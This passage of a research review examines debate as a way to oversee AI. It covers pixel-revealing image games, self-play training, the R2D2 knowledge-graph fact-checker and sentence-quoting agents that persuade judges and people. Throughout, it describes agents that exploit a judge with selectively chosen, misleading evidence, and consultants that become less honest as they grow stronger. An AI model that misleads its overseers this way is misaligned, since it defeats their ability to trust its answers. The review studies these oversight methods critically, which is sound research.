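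Debate holds up much better. At full strength it ends between 4.0 points below the averaging agent and 1.8 points above it, and it beats consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points. The likely reason is the same as in the adding-up example in the first section. A freak view usually needs four particular cells, but a debater who wants to exploit it controls only two. The opponent uses the other two to spoil the view, so the debater no longer gains by claiming a 9 based on it.

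Debate's lead over averaging is much smaller. Even with both debaters at the equal strength that suits debate best, it beats averaging by 2.9 points on whitened Fashion-MNIST, 1.9 on MNIST and less than one point on the other four. Its lead is similarly small over a consultant at its own best setting, which is usually close to random. On MNIST, about three points of the five-point lead in the research agenda therefore come from the consultant's losses as it grew stronger, and about two come from debate's improvement on the average.

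The protocols rank differently when measured by the accuracy of the judge's own verdicts. Under consultancy, judge accuracy first rises with the agent's strength, because better cells help, then falls as the agent starts to exploit the judge. Accuracy peaks 78% to 95% of the way to full strength on five of the six sets, and on raw MNIST it rises all the way to full strength. With each protocol at its best setting, consultancy gives higher judge accuracy on four sets, and debate leads by at most 1.2 points on the other two. In a debate, two of the four cells come from an opponent trying to obscure the picture, which is a heavy handicap with so few cells. The experimenters suggest giving the first debater three cells and the opponent one.

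Changing the two debaters' strengths separately shows that a stronger opponent usually makes the first debater's label slightly more honest but lowers the judge's accuracy. Strengthening the first debater raises the judge's accuracy. Someone who wants to train an agent and use its answers would accept a strong opponent, but someone who relies on the judge's verdict might prefer a weaker one.

### Training the judge on the game itself

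The theory of debate assumes a judge that lacks computing power but otherwise reasons well. If debate helps only by protecting a naive, frozen judge from carefully selected evidence, its success would have little to do with that theory.

To test this, the experimenters also trained judges on the games they would have to judge. At each step, the agents found their best play against the current judge, the judge classified the picture from the cells they revealed, and the program adjusted the judge towards the true label. Only the judge learned. The agents searched again after every change, so the two sides could not get stuck in a cycle of adapting to each other, and training was stable.

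Searching the full game at every step would take too long, so each protocol gets 1,296 evaluations per picture. The consultant tries 1,296 random views. In the two-turn debate, the first debater tries 36 pairs of cells, and the opponent tries 36 replies to each. In the four-turn debate, each side tries six cells at every turn.

The opponent's goal depends on which of three scoring rules is used. Under the asymmetric rule, the opponent names no label and only attacks the first debater's. There is no penalty for attacking, which may leave the judge with too little confidence in good answers. Under the symmetric rule, the opponent names a label before any cells are revealed, and the first debater's payoff is p(its label) − p(the opponent's label). The third rule uses the same payoff but lets the opponent wait until all four cells are revealed before naming a label.

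The 2018 judge saw only pixels. Here the experimenters trained one set of judges in that way and another that also saw the label the first debater had named, along with the opponent's if it had one. They also trained a control for every debate judge. The control judge sees the four cells that the agents selected, but in shuffled order, so it cannot tell who revealed which. The MNIST results were:

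| Game | Judge accuracy, labels hidden | Shuffled control | Selection accuracy, labels hidden | Judge accuracy, labels shown | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | – | – | 94.4% | – |
| Asymmetric, two turns | 92.3% | 87.0% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| Asymmetric, four turns | 85.2% | 73.7% | 86.8% | 88.9% | 87.9% |
| Symmetric, two turns | 58.4% | 57.9% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 93.3% |
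| Symmetric, four turns | 58.6% | 57.8% | 88.6% | 88.3% | 88.1% |
| Opponent names last, two turns | 87.8% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% | 93.8% |
| Opponent names last, four turns | 81.4% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 88.8% | 87.6% |

No version of debate beat consultancy on MNIST. On whitened Fashion-MNIST with the labels shown, symmetric two-turn debate had slightly higher selection accuracy than consultancy, at 76.2% against 75.5%. In a later run on CIFAR-10, two-turn debate reached 46.0% against 44.9%, a lead the experimenters do not think is statistically significant. Each figure comes from a single trained judge. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, one shuffled control scored 2.4 points higher than its paired debate judge despite having less information, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

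On whitened Fashion-MNIST, debate and consultancy both score around 76%, though a judge with the right four cells can reach nearly 97%. Limited room for improvement therefore doesn't explain the similar scores, as it could on MNIST, where consultancy is already within a few points of the best possible score.

A stronger search had made the consultant less honest against the frozen judge, but it raised selection accuracy when the judge was trained. In a separate set of runs on whitened Fashion-MNIST, selection accuracy was 73.6% when the consultant tried 324 views per picture and 76.6% when it tried 1,296. On CIFAR-10, going from 144 views to 1,296 raised selection accuracy from 44.9% to 47.0%. But 1,296 views are only 2.2% of the total, so these runs cannot rule out that a consultant that tried every view would find weaknesses in a trained judge too.

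With the labels shown, judge accuracy and selection accuracy are nearly identical in every game, because the judge has learned to accept the first debater's label nearly every time. If it accepted every label regardless of the cells, the agent would have no incentive to choose the true one, and the judge would start making mistakes that its training penalises. So its verdict must still depend on the cells enough that most false labels score worse than the true one. Some false labels still get through, because four cells are not enough to check a whole picture.

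With the labels hidden, judges that are shown who revealed each cell score 5.3 points higher than the shuffled controls in the asymmetric two-turn game and 11.5 points higher in the four-turn game. This advantage may not come from the adversarial structure, because a judge that sees which cells the first debater picked can also infer which digit it is defending, and that digit is usually the right one. When the judge is given the label, the advantage almost disappears. The experimenters acknowledge this confounder. The two sets of judges also had somewhat different networks, so the comparison between them isn't exact.

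Four-turn debates did worse than two-turn debates in almost every comparison, and the experimenters found no clear explanation. Limited search may be part of the reason. When the program solved the whole game against the frozen judge, the two lengths gave nearly the same selection accuracy. With sampled search, each player in the four-turn game picks from only six of the cells still available, so it may never consider the one it needs.

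### When both debaters give the same answer

In the two-turn game under the symmetric rule with hidden labels, the first debater picks the correct digit about 94% of the time, but the judge is right only 58.4% of the time, slightly below the 60.6% that the original judge gets from random cells.

The scoring rule causes this. Suppose the picture clearly shows a 7 and the first debater says so. Any other digit would lose, so the opponent's best choice is also 7. The payoff is then p(7) − p(7), which is zero whatever the judge sees. Neither debater gains anything by choosing one cell over another, so the judge learns from what are effectively random cells. With the labels shown, the symmetric game scores as well as the others, presumably because the judge can rely on the label even when the cells are no use. Reporting only that score would hide the problem.

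Irving and colleagues also allowed both agents to give the same answer, so the failure could affect other debates. The experimenters advise against fixing this in realistic systems by making the debaters disagree, because there is no reliable way to tell whether two free-form answers really differ, and training against a measure of similarity could have side effects. Allowing agreement does not weaken the theoretical argument, since a debater who gives a wrong answer can still lose to one who gives the right answer.

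Their preferred fix is the third rule, under which the opponent names its label last. If the first debater's label has the highest score once all the cells are revealed, the opponent can do no better than name it too, and the payoff is zero. If another label is ahead, the opponent names that one and the first debater loses. The first debater therefore needs cells that put its label on top, while the opponent needs cells that put any other label there. The rule raised judge accuracy from 58.4% to 87.8% in the two-turn game with hidden labels. The plain asymmetric rule did better, at 92.3%, so the main reason to prefer naming last is the expectation that free criticism will cause trouble in less artificial debates.

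The experimenters dropped another design because it performed so badly. They trained the judge to give a single number, the probability that the first debater's label was correct, and the debaters played to raise or lower that number. Selection accuracy fell to between 9.8% and 10.3% for ten of the thirteen judges, which is what blind guessing would give. The best of the other three reached 20.4%. The judge's training loss, the usual sign of whether a network is learning, still fell steadily.

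A judge like this can score well by its own measure and still be useless. If nine out of ten labels it receives are wrong, it can rate every label as probably wrong. All ten labels then get about the same low score, so naming the true one raises the agent's score very little, and the labels stay wrong. That is probably what happened here, though the experimenters do not trace it in detail. They recommend training the judge on the quantity the protocol is supposed to produce, here a probability for each of the ten possible answers. They don't know how to do this for open-ended questions, where nobody can list the possible answers.

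### What the opponent contributes

The experimenters conclude that the opponent acts mostly as a regulariser, which keeps an optimiser away from extreme solutions, here the rare views that fool a frozen judge. Once the judge has learned to resist misleading views, the opponent has less to prevent, and debate loses its lead. If debate worked here as the complexity argument describes, its advantage should have survived training, because only the trained judge has learned how the evidence was selected.

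This seems the best reading of the results, but it weakens the case for debate less than it may seem to. Training the judge required a true label for every picture, and an overseer with those labels could reward the agent directly for being right. The experimenters note that people can learn to judge better only to a limited extent, so a human overseer is probably more like the frozen judge than the trained one. With a frozen judge, debate was clearly safer than a strong consultant.

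Averaging over random evidence protected the frozen judge about as well as debate did, but this result depends on the images, because most random views of a 4 look more like a 4 than like anything else. The experimenters contrast this with a question about a book. A few random lines will rarely contain the answer, and the average verdict of people who each read different random lines could easily be wrong. The averaging agent might then do hardly better than guessing. Debate might add more in such a setting, but these experiments don't show that it would.

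The experimenters also wonder whether limited evidence is the right handicap for the judge. A judge with unlimited computing power and only four cells would not need arguments, since it could work out the best ones for both sides itself. Arguments save a judge work, so debate may help most when the judge can see everything but cannot think it through, which is the opposite of the situation the image games test.

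The experiments included a very small version of argument, in which each agent attached a 0 or 1 to every cell it revealed. These symbols had no fixed meaning, so any meaning had to emerge as the judge learned. In principle, a debater could use them to convey something it had worked out from the whole picture. On whitened Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding the symbols raised or lowered judge accuracy by about one point at most. The judge did respond to them, but the agents used them mainly to repeat the first debater's label, which the judge could already see. Four bits can convey very little of an argument, so the result is better evidence about these small networks than about debates in words.

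The experimenters don't rule out that larger judges might make better use of an opponent. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate between language models beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that extra rounds of debate were more useful with a weaker judge, so a stronger judge may not gain more from every part of the protocol.

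### Noughts and crosses as a test of training

All the agents in the image games choose their moves by search, but a language model would have to learn to debate while its opponent was also learning. The agenda on asymmetric debate identifies this as a practical obstacle. Standard methods can train a model to maximise a reward, but debate needs a model that does well against the best possible opponent. Search in the style of DeepMind's game programs cannot replace learning here, because a language model has far more possible moves than a chess player.

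The agenda's author used noughts and crosses to compare methods of training two neural networks against each other. Each method used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes a network in small steps to increase its reward.

In the simplest version, the current X player played the current O player, and the program updated both after each step. This was unstable and gave the worst play. In the second version, the program drew four opponents at random from saved versions, including the current one, and trained each player to raise its average score against them. Progress was mostly smooth, but performance sometimes jumped or collapsed without warning. The third version drew four opponents in the same way but trained the player only against the one that did best against it. This was the most stable version and produced the best play.

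Training a player against the toughest of the four opponents is closer to what debate requires than training it on its average result against them, since an answer should survive the best objection to it. With an average, the player can make up for a loss to one opponent by beating three weak ones. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, also trained against earlier versions of itself. Training against earlier versions might help with the failure that Irving and colleagues foresaw, in which honest agents forget how to catch lies because they no longer meet any. Versions saved early in training would still lie, so the honest agents would keep practicing.

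Noughts and crosses has no judge and nothing to lie about, so these runs can show whether training becomes stable but not whether it leads to honesty. Playing against past versions also requires a lot of storage for large models, because each version has to be saved. The author still expects that stable debate training will need some form of it.

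## Checking facts in knowledge graphs: a trained system measured on benchmarks

*Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs with Debate Dynamics* (Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna and colleagues, 2020) introduced R2D2 (Reveal Relations using Debate Dynamics), a system that checks facts in databases. The team, from Siemens and the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, trained two agents to argue for and against a fact and a judge to decide whether it was true. They took the idea of debate from Irving and colleagues but used it for a different purpose. Most programs for this task gave a score without reasons, and the team hoped that debate would make the decision easier to follow without making it less accurate. They therefore compared R2D2 mainly with other fact-checking programs.

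### How the agents argue

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple, such as (Michael Jordan, has profession, basketball player). People, places and things are points in the graph, and each fact is a labelled arrow between two of them. Large graphs lack many true facts and contain some false ones. R2D2's main task is triple classification, which means deciding whether a given triple is true.

Agent 1 always argues that the triple is true, and agent 2 that it is false. An argument is a path through the graph. The agent starts at the subject and takes two steps, following an arrow or staying put at each one. The agents take turns for three rounds, so the judge sees six paths.

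The paper illustrates this with a two-round debate on whether Michael Jordan is a basketball player. Agent 1 points out that Jordan plays for the Chicago Bulls, a team in the National Basketball Association (NBA). Agent 2 replies that Jordan plays a role in *Space Jam*, a children's film. Agent 1 adds the Washington Wizards, another NBA team, and agent 2 adds the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team. The judge decides that the triple is true.

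Neither of agent 2's paths contradicts the claim, since an actor or a baseball player can also play basketball. The paths only make other occupations look more likely. As in the pixel games, an agent can choose misleading evidence but cannot make it up.

The graph can be wrong, however. A companion workshop paper by the same team, *Debate Dynamics for Human-comprehensible Fact-checking on Knowledge Graphs* (2020), describes a hypothetical debate about Barack Obama's nationality. One agent cites a birthplace in Kenya, which the graph's builders had taken from an unreliable website. A user who notices the error can replace Kenya with Hawaii, which changes the verdict. If the system gave only a plausibility score, the user would have no evidence to check or correct. The team also saw R2D2 as a first step towards debates in natural language, because a path is easy to turn into a sentence.

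### The score and the rewards

The judge is a small neural network. For each path, a part of it called f takes in the path together with the relation and object of the disputed triple, and turns them into a list of numbers, y. The judge adds up the six lists and computes

t = σ(w · ReLU(W Σy))

W and w are weights the judge learns, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The judge accepts the triple if t exceeds a threshold, which the experimenters set using separate validation data.

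The judge does not receive the subject of the triple, because it could then use what it had learned about that subject in training instead of the paths. If the triple states that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, the judge receives only the claim that an unnamed person is a basketball player, and the paths showing that this person plays for the Bulls and appeared in *Space Jam*.

To reward the agents, the judge also scores each path separately:

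s = w · ReLU(Wy)

Agent 1 receives a reward of s for each of its paths, and agent 2 receives −s. Both learn with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes choices more likely when they have led to higher rewards than usual.

The judge learns from true labels. Its loss is the standard cross-entropy,

L = −[φ log t + (1 − φ) log(1 − t)]

where φ is 1 for a true triple and 0 for a false one. The formula printed in the paper has no minus sign and misplaces the second logarithm, but the text calls it cross-entropy, so this is probably a misprint.

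The graph supplies the true triples. For each one, the program makes a triple to use as a false example by swapping the object for another that occurs with the same relation, so one profession replaces another. The new triple must not already be in the graph, but it could still be true because the graph is incomplete. Hildebrandt and colleagues say that a missing fact is unknown rather than false, but the judge needs negative examples, and swapping objects is a practical way to get them.

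At first only the judge learns, because the agents' rewards aren't very informative until it can tell good evidence from bad. Training then alternates between the judge and the agents. The 2018 experimenters had frozen their judge because training it during debates requires the right answers, but here the graph provides them. According to Hildebrandt and colleagues, the early phase works because an agent can supply useful evidence even when its paths don't support its own side. That suggests the system might classify facts fairly well with little competition between the agents.

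### Accuracy on two benchmarks

The team tested R2D2 on two standard graphs. FB15k-237 has about 310,000 facts, mostly about culture, sport and politics. WN18RR has about 93,000 facts about how words relate to each other. The competing programs represent entities and relations as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and use them to calculate how plausible a triple is.

The table gives accuracy on equal numbers of true and false triples, along with ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true triple scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. R2D2+ is a version that uses embeddings from TransE, one of the competitors, and keeps them fixed during training.

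| Method | FB15k-237, accuracy | FB15k-237, ROC AUC | WN18RR, accuracy | WN18RR, ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.739 | 0.803 | 0.804 | 0.872 |
| ComplEx | 0.738 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.860 |
| SimplE | 0.703 | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.742 |
| TransE | 0.673 | 0.736 | 0.690 | 0.732 |
| TransR | 0.612 | 0.651 | 0.721 | 0.792 |
| R2D2 | 0.751 | 0.848 | 0.726 | 0.808 |
| R2D2+ | 0.764 | 0.857 | 0.804 | 0.893 |

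Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude that R2D2 outperforms every baseline on both graphs and on every measure, but this is true only of FB15k-237. There it leads DistMult by 1.2 points in accuracy and by more in ROC AUC. On WN18RR, plain R2D2 is 7.8 points behind DistMult in accuracy and R2D2+ only equals it, though R2D2+ leads in ROC AUC and in the area under the precision-recall curve.

The team blames the poor result on how sparse WN18RR is. An entity has 2.2 connections on average, compared with 19.7 in FB15k-237, so the agents have few paths to choose from. The borrowed embeddings fix the accuracy problem but partly undermine the original purpose, because they carry information about the graph that a user reading the six paths can't see.

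The accuracy figures also rest on more evidence than the six paths in a single debate. Because the agents choose their steps partly at random, the program runs 50 debates on each triple and averages the judge's scores. That makes 300 paths per triple, many of them probably repeats. The paper does not report how often the judge is right after one debate, which is all a user would normally read.

The honest agent won on 75.1% of the FB15k-237 triples. This is also the judge's accuracy, because there are only two verdicts and the agents' sides are fixed. The agents don't choose their sides, so the experiment has no selection accuracy.

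The 75.1% is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the judge would be with no arguments. The judge sees the relation and the object, and some objects are much more common than others. Suppose that 60% of the people in a graph are American and that the program picks false nationalities evenly from about 100 countries. Hardly any false triples will then contain "United States", so a judge that accepts every triple containing it and rejects the rest would be right about 80% of the time without looking at any paths. Hildebrandt and colleagues acknowledge that the judge exploits skews in the data, but they don't say how evenly the program picks its replacements, so the size of this effect is unknown. The comparison between programs is still fair because the competing programs could exploit the same skews, but the skews may have raised the absolute figures considerably.

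The companion paper gives a higher figure, 82.4%, from an early experiment on FB15k-237. That test covered only five relations (gender, profession, nationality, ethnicity and religion), so it does not show that the earlier version was better.

### Ranking possible answers

R2D2 can also fill gaps in a graph, a task called link prediction. Given "Michael Jordan" and "has profession", the program runs 100 debates on each candidate profession and ranks the candidates by the judge's average score. This takes so much computation that the team limited it to a few relations. On FB15k-237, these were profession, nationality, ethnicity and religion. On Hetionet, a biomedical graph with 2.25 million facts, the team had it predict which genes are associated with a disease and which diseases a drug treats.

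The most interesting comparison is with MINERVA, an earlier program in which a single agent walks from the subject to the entity it proposes as the answer. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) in the table is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, so first place counts as 1 and fourth place as 0.25. Hits@k is the share of cases in which the correct answer ranks in the top k.

| Measure | FB15k-237 subset, MINERVA | FB15k-237 subset, R2D2 | Hetionet subset, MINERVA | Hetionet subset, R2D2 |
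|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRR | 0.580 | 0.589 | 0.174 | 0.206 |
| Hits@1 | 0.448 | 0.459 | 0.097 | 0.090 |
| Hits@3 | 0.657 | 0.665 | 0.180 | 0.219 |
| Hits@10 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.364 | 0.455 |

The two methods perform almost equally on FB15k-237. On Hetionet, R2D2 ranks the right answer in the top ten much more often, but in first place slightly less often.

MINERVA has one agent and R2D2 has two, but MINERVA is not a consultancy condition. Its agent has to find the answer by following a path through the graph, and there is no judge. R2D2 starts with a candidate answer and uses a trained network to score how well the evidence fits it. Either difference could account for the gap on Hetionet.

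### Two agents that never answer each other

In the debates that Irving and colleagues had in mind, each statement responds to the one before. R2D2's agents take turns, but each agent chooses its steps using only the disputed triple and its own moves so far. If agent 1 cites the Bulls, agent 2 does not receive that path, so its *Space Jam* path looks like a reply only because it comes second.

The rewards don't depend on the opponent either. Each agent's reward is the sum of its own paths' scores, so the game is not zero-sum. An agent can weaken its opponent's case and get no reward for it. Suppose a judge works with single numbers and both its weights equal 1. Agent 1's path has y = 2, which alone gives t = σ(2), or 88%. Agent 2 then finds a path with y = −3. The sum is −1, ReLU turns it into 0, and t falls to σ(0), or 50%. Agent 2's path has cancelled its opponent's evidence, but scored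 separately it gives ReLU(−3) = 0, so Agent 2's reward is zero. A real judge has many more dimensions and may not behave this starkly, but its reward has the same form.

The judge cannot follow an exchange either, because it adds up the six lists without knowing which agent supplied each path or in what order the paths came. This makes it similar to the shuffled controls in the 2026 image experiments. The team also tried judges that read the arguments in sequence through a recurrent network, but both accuracy and argument quality got worse.

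The agents still influence each other indirectly, through the judge's training. If agent 2 keeps finding evidence of rival professions, the judge learns how much weight to give it, and this changes which evidence agent 1 is rewarded for finding. Hildebrandt and colleagues describe the agents as "sparse, adversarial feature generators", which fits R2D2 better than "debate" does, because two agents with opposite preferences pick out a few facts and the judge, a classifier, learns to use them.

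The paper reports no control that could show whether the agents' opposite preferences help. One control would give a single agent all six paths and train a judge on those. Another would reward both agents whenever the judge is right. A third would use random paths. The team nearly had this one, because in the first phase the judge learns from untrained agents, and its accuracy at the end of that phase would have been a useful baseline. The single-agent control seems especially important because, in the 2026 image experiments, debate had no clear lead over consultancy once the judge had trained on the evidence from the game, as R2D2's judge does. The team also suggests that seeing both sides makes the judge robust to contradictory or corrupted data, but reports no test with corrupted data.

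### Leaving out one side

To examine the two agents separately, Hildebrandt and colleagues ran an experiment in which they trained R2D2 on FB15k-237 as usual, then withheld one agent's paths from the judge at test time. The judge accepted 18.8% more triples as true when it saw only agent 1's paths, and 70.2% fewer when it saw only agent 2's. They conclude that the debate works as intended and that each agent has learned to find evidence that the judge counts in that agent's favour.

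The second half of that conclusion is well supported, because an agent that picked paths without regard to its side would not produce such large shifts in opposite directions. But the experiment measures how often the judge answers "true", which can differ from how often it is right.

The paper does not report what share of the triples the judge originally accepted, but suppose it was half. With agent 2 alone, the judge would then accept about 15%. Because half of the test triples are true, it would wrongly reject at least 35% of all triples, so its accuracy could be at most 65%. With agent 1 alone, it would accept about 59%, and its accuracy could be as high as 91%. The published figures therefore don't rule out that agent 1 does as well alone as in a debate.

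Even an accuracy figure from this experiment would be a poor measure of consultancy, because the judge was trained on the sum of six paths from two opposed agents but tested on three paths from one. A consultant would supply all six paths to a judge trained with only one agent.

The large drop without agent 1 probably reflects how knowledge graphs store information. They contain only positive statements, so they have no arrow for "Jordan is not a dentist". A fact can have direct support, such as a contract with a basketball team, but the evidence against it is usually a rival fact, such as a different profession. A rival birthplace would be decisive because a person has only one, but people can have several professions, nationalities or religions. With little direct evidence on either side, a sensible judge would lean towards rejecting the triple and would need agent 1's paths to accept it.

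### People in the judge's seat

To test whether the arguments were meaningful to people, the team set up an online quiz with ten statements about anonymous celebrities, such as "Person 2 has the profession engineer". Each statement was followed by the six paths from a debate, rewritten as sentences and shuffled to hide which agent had picked each one. Participants judged whether each statement was true and rated their confidence. The team sent 109 invitations, and 44 people took part (45 according to the supplement).

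Participants answered correctly 81.8% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they felt rather or absolutely certain, and 68.4% of the time when they felt uncertain. The majority answer was correct for nine of the ten statements, and R2D2's judge also got nine right.

Both failed on the same statement, that Person 6 is a Methodist. The six facts were that the person had been a prime minister, had held government office in the United Kingdom, was a scientist, was influenced by Friedrich Hayek, was Caucasian, and belonged to the Church of England. Only the last fact bears directly on the question, and it wrongly suggests that the statement is false. Person 6 was Margaret Thatcher, who belonged to both churches at different times. The quiz instructions had warned that people can have more than one religion, but most participants still voted "false".

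The mistake is a small real-life version of the right-hand column in the first section's adding-up example, where the falsehood has one striking item and the truth has nothing as strong. The system got the answer wrong even though every fact was genuine and the honest agent had three paths.

Hildebrandt and colleagues took the agreement between the majority and the judge as a sign that the judge is "aligned with human intuition", but ten statements are too few to establish that. A majority that gets nine out of ten right could have a long-run success rate between about 55% and nearly 100%. Some statements were also very easy. Person 1, whom participants had to recognise as a woman, had an Oscar nomination for Best Actress, and Person 9, supposedly a woman, had won an award for the best male country singer.

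The quiz also had no comparison groups that saw no facts, random facts, or facts from only one agent. Someone guessing without the facts might well say that a random celebrity is probably not a Calvinist, an engineer or a citizen of the Austrian Empire, and would be right each time. The quiz therefore shows that people can often reach the right answer from R2D2's paths, but not that two opposed agents choose better paths than one would. The test was hard in one respect, because the team did not filter or rank the paths, and it believes that doing so would have made the results clearer.

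### Arguments that made no sense

The team also read the paths and found many of them reasonable. To show that a person had a certain nationality, an agent often cited a birthplace in that country. But "quite often" the arguments made no intuitive sense. In a debate on whether Richard Feynman was American, agent 1 noted that Feynman had lived in Queens, which is in the United States. Agent 2 replied that Feynman was of Russian ethnicity and that Russians live in Tajikistan.

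Hildebrandt and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that an agent has trouble finding meaningful evidence when its side is wrong. This is encouraging for debate because it fits the hunch that the truth has better evidence, but the team formed this impression from reading examples and did not count them. Another is that the judge may give little weight to the second step of a path. An agent would then get no useful reward for choosing that step well, which could be why it is so often irrelevant. In the quiz, participants read that Person 5 had appeared in *Little Women* and that Winona Ryder had received an award nomination for it, which has no bearing on whether Person 5 is a Calvinist.

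Repetition may have a similar cause, though the team does not discuss it. A nomination shared with Teri Hatcher appears twice among Person 1's six facts, once with the added detail that Hatcher had dated Ryan Seacrest. Since R2D2 rewards each path separately, an agent that has found a strong first step can reuse it and earn another reward, even if the second path gives the judge no new information.

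The team's last explanation matters most for a system meant to be transparent. The judge's embeddings can encode knowledge that the path does not show the reader. For example, Agent 1 argued that Nelson Mandela was an actor because he was friends with Naomi Campbell, who had dated Leonardo DiCaprio. This seems absurd to a reader who doesn't know that FB15k-237 lists both Campbell and DiCaprio as actors and that people tend to have friends in their own profession.

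A user can therefore read the same six paths as the judge and still not know why they led to its decision. The paper says that the judge decides "solely" from the arguments, but how it evaluates them also depends on what it learned about Campbell and DiCaprio in training. By the standard of faithfulness, R2D2 is more transparent than a bare score because the paths are the judge's actual input, but they are only part of the explanation.

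### What came after R2D2

The next system from the Siemens and Munich group, PoLo, had only one agent. *Neural Multi-Hop Reasoning With Logical Rules on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Liu, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2021) extended MINERVA with a bonus for following patterns already known to be informative. One such pattern is that a drug may treat a disease if the drug binds to the same gene as another drug that treats the disease. PoLo reached an MRR of 0.402 on finding new uses for drugs in Hetionet, compared with 0.370 for MINERVA. Liu and colleagues cite R2D2 but did not test it. R2D2's MRR of 0.206 is not directly comparable, because R2D2 also had to predict links between genes and diseases, and the two papers use different ranking methods.

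Edwards, Nilsson and colleagues at the drug company AstraZeneca made the same choice in *Explainable Biomedical Recommendations via Reinforcement Learning Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs* (2021). They describe R2D2 as MINERVA "with debate dynamics" but ran only MINERVA and PoLo. Across Hetionet and two larger company graphs, MINERVA's MRR was on average 13.5% higher than that of the best baselines. They warn that researchers calculate ranking measures in different ways, which makes figures from different papers hard to compare. Their results suggest that walking along paths suits biomedical graphs well even without an opponent, but the team did not test whether adding one would help.

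Path-walking programs have done less well on the standard benchmarks. Liu and colleagues found that PoLo trailed most embedding methods on FB15k-237. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) lists slow learning from sparse rewards and a "cold start" among the known problems of such programs. R2D2's design partly eases both, because the judge scores every path and trains before the agents do. A later single-agent fact-checker, described in *Reinforcement Learning-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Fact-checking* (2023), can justify the claim that a coach plays hockey by following a path from the coach to a team and then to the team's sport. On another claim, its agent never left the starting point, so the path gave no evidence for or against the claim.

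*Ontology-Enhanced Knowledge Graph Completion using Large Language Models* (2025) found that methods built on large language models were better suited overall to triple classification, though their results varied a lot between measures. Its own system had the best average results on three graphs, but two of these were modified versions of FB15k-237 and WN18RR, so its scores can't be compared with R2D2's. R2D2 is almost certainly no longer competitive as a fact-checker, but measuring how far behind it is would require a test on the same data.

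Several of the newer systems use "debate" to describe agents that cooperate toward a shared goal. In *Debate on Graph* (2024), a team of language models with different roles simplifies a question one step at a time. In *Harnessing Diverse Perspectives* (2025), four agents discuss a doubtful triple for up to three rounds and then take a majority vote. They usually agreed within two rounds, but about 12% of cases ended in a tie, which a fifth agent settled. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026) uses votes and debates to decide which candidate facts should enter a new graph, and another agent then checks the selected facts against the source text. Agents that share a goal can catch each other's honest mistakes, but these systems don't test whether competition restrains a dishonest agent.

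*Debate over Mixed-knowledge* comes a little closer to R2D2 because it has a judge. One agent searches the graph, another searches written documents, and the judge combines their answers. The agents use different sources but are not assigned opposing answers to defend. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contrasts this approach with its own policy for a missing fact, which is to look for supporting text and abstain if none can certify the fact. R2D2's judge cannot abstain, so it had to give a verdict on Thatcher's religion from six facts that could not settle the question.

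## Choosing sentences and patient data: learned evidence selection

Quoting a text is closer to making an argument than revealing a pixel or a database entry is. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) built agents that quote sentences from a passage to persuade a model that cannot see the rest of it. They then tried the same quotations on people. A later experiment applied the idea to medicine, with agents that reveal a patient's measurements to defend a treatment. In both experiments, the agents learn which evidence to reveal but don't write any text.

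### Finding the most persuasive sentence

Perez and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice reading tests written for Chinese students of English. RACE has articles and stories with four answers per question, and DREAM has dialogues with three. Teachers had written the wrong answers to sound plausible, so an agent defending one usually had something to quote. In early trials on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from the passage, the agents could convince the judge only of the right answer.

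Each answer has its own agent, and the judge is a model already trained on such questions. On each turn, the agent for answer i quotes the sentence s that gives

max_s p(i | s and the sentences already quoted, question, answers)

where p is the judge's probability for that answer.

None of the judges generates text. The simplest compare the words of the passage with the words of each answer. The strongest are two sizes of BERT, a neural network that Google had trained on large amounts of text. They read the sentences and score each answer. With the whole passage, the word-matching judges got 30% to 33% of RACE questions right, and the two BERT judges got 65.4% and 69.4%. Random guessing gets 25%.

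Search agents try every sentence on the judge and keep the best one. Learned agents are BERT networks trained to predict the judge's reactions, so they don't need to consult it when they choose a sentence. Their training requires only the judge's reactions, not the correct answers, so they can train on many more questions than the judge did. Perez and colleagues also hoped that learned agents would exploit the judge's quirks less often, because quirks are hard to predict.

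### How far one sentence persuades a person

For 100 questions from each test, people recruited online read the question, the answers and a single sentence. The table gives the percentage who chose the answer that the sentence was meant to support.

| Who picked the sentence | RACE, right answer | RACE, wrong answer | DREAM, right answer | DREAM, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence shown | 52.5 | 15.8 | 43.3 | 28.4 |
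| People | 75.1 | 30.4 | 84.9 | 33.5 |
| Search on the smaller BERT | 68.4 | 28.4 | 82.5 | 34.6 |
| Search on the larger BERT | 71.0 | 29.9 | 79.4 | 38.7 |
| Learned agent | 74.6 | 31.1 | 77.3 | 36.3 |

The learned agent, here the version that predicts the judge's probability, was about as persuasive on RACE as the people who picked sentences by hand. Perez and colleagues stress that it succeeded more than twice as often with right answers as with wrong ones. That fits the hunch behind debate that the truth has better evidence, but the comparison exaggerates the difference, because people often guessed the right answer without reading anything. Right answers still gained more when the agent's quotation is compared with no sentence. The quotation added 22 points for a right answer and 15 for a wrong one on RACE, and 34 and 8 on DREAM. Even so, an agent with no opponent could nearly double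 how often people chose a wrong answer on RACE by quoting one genuine sentence.

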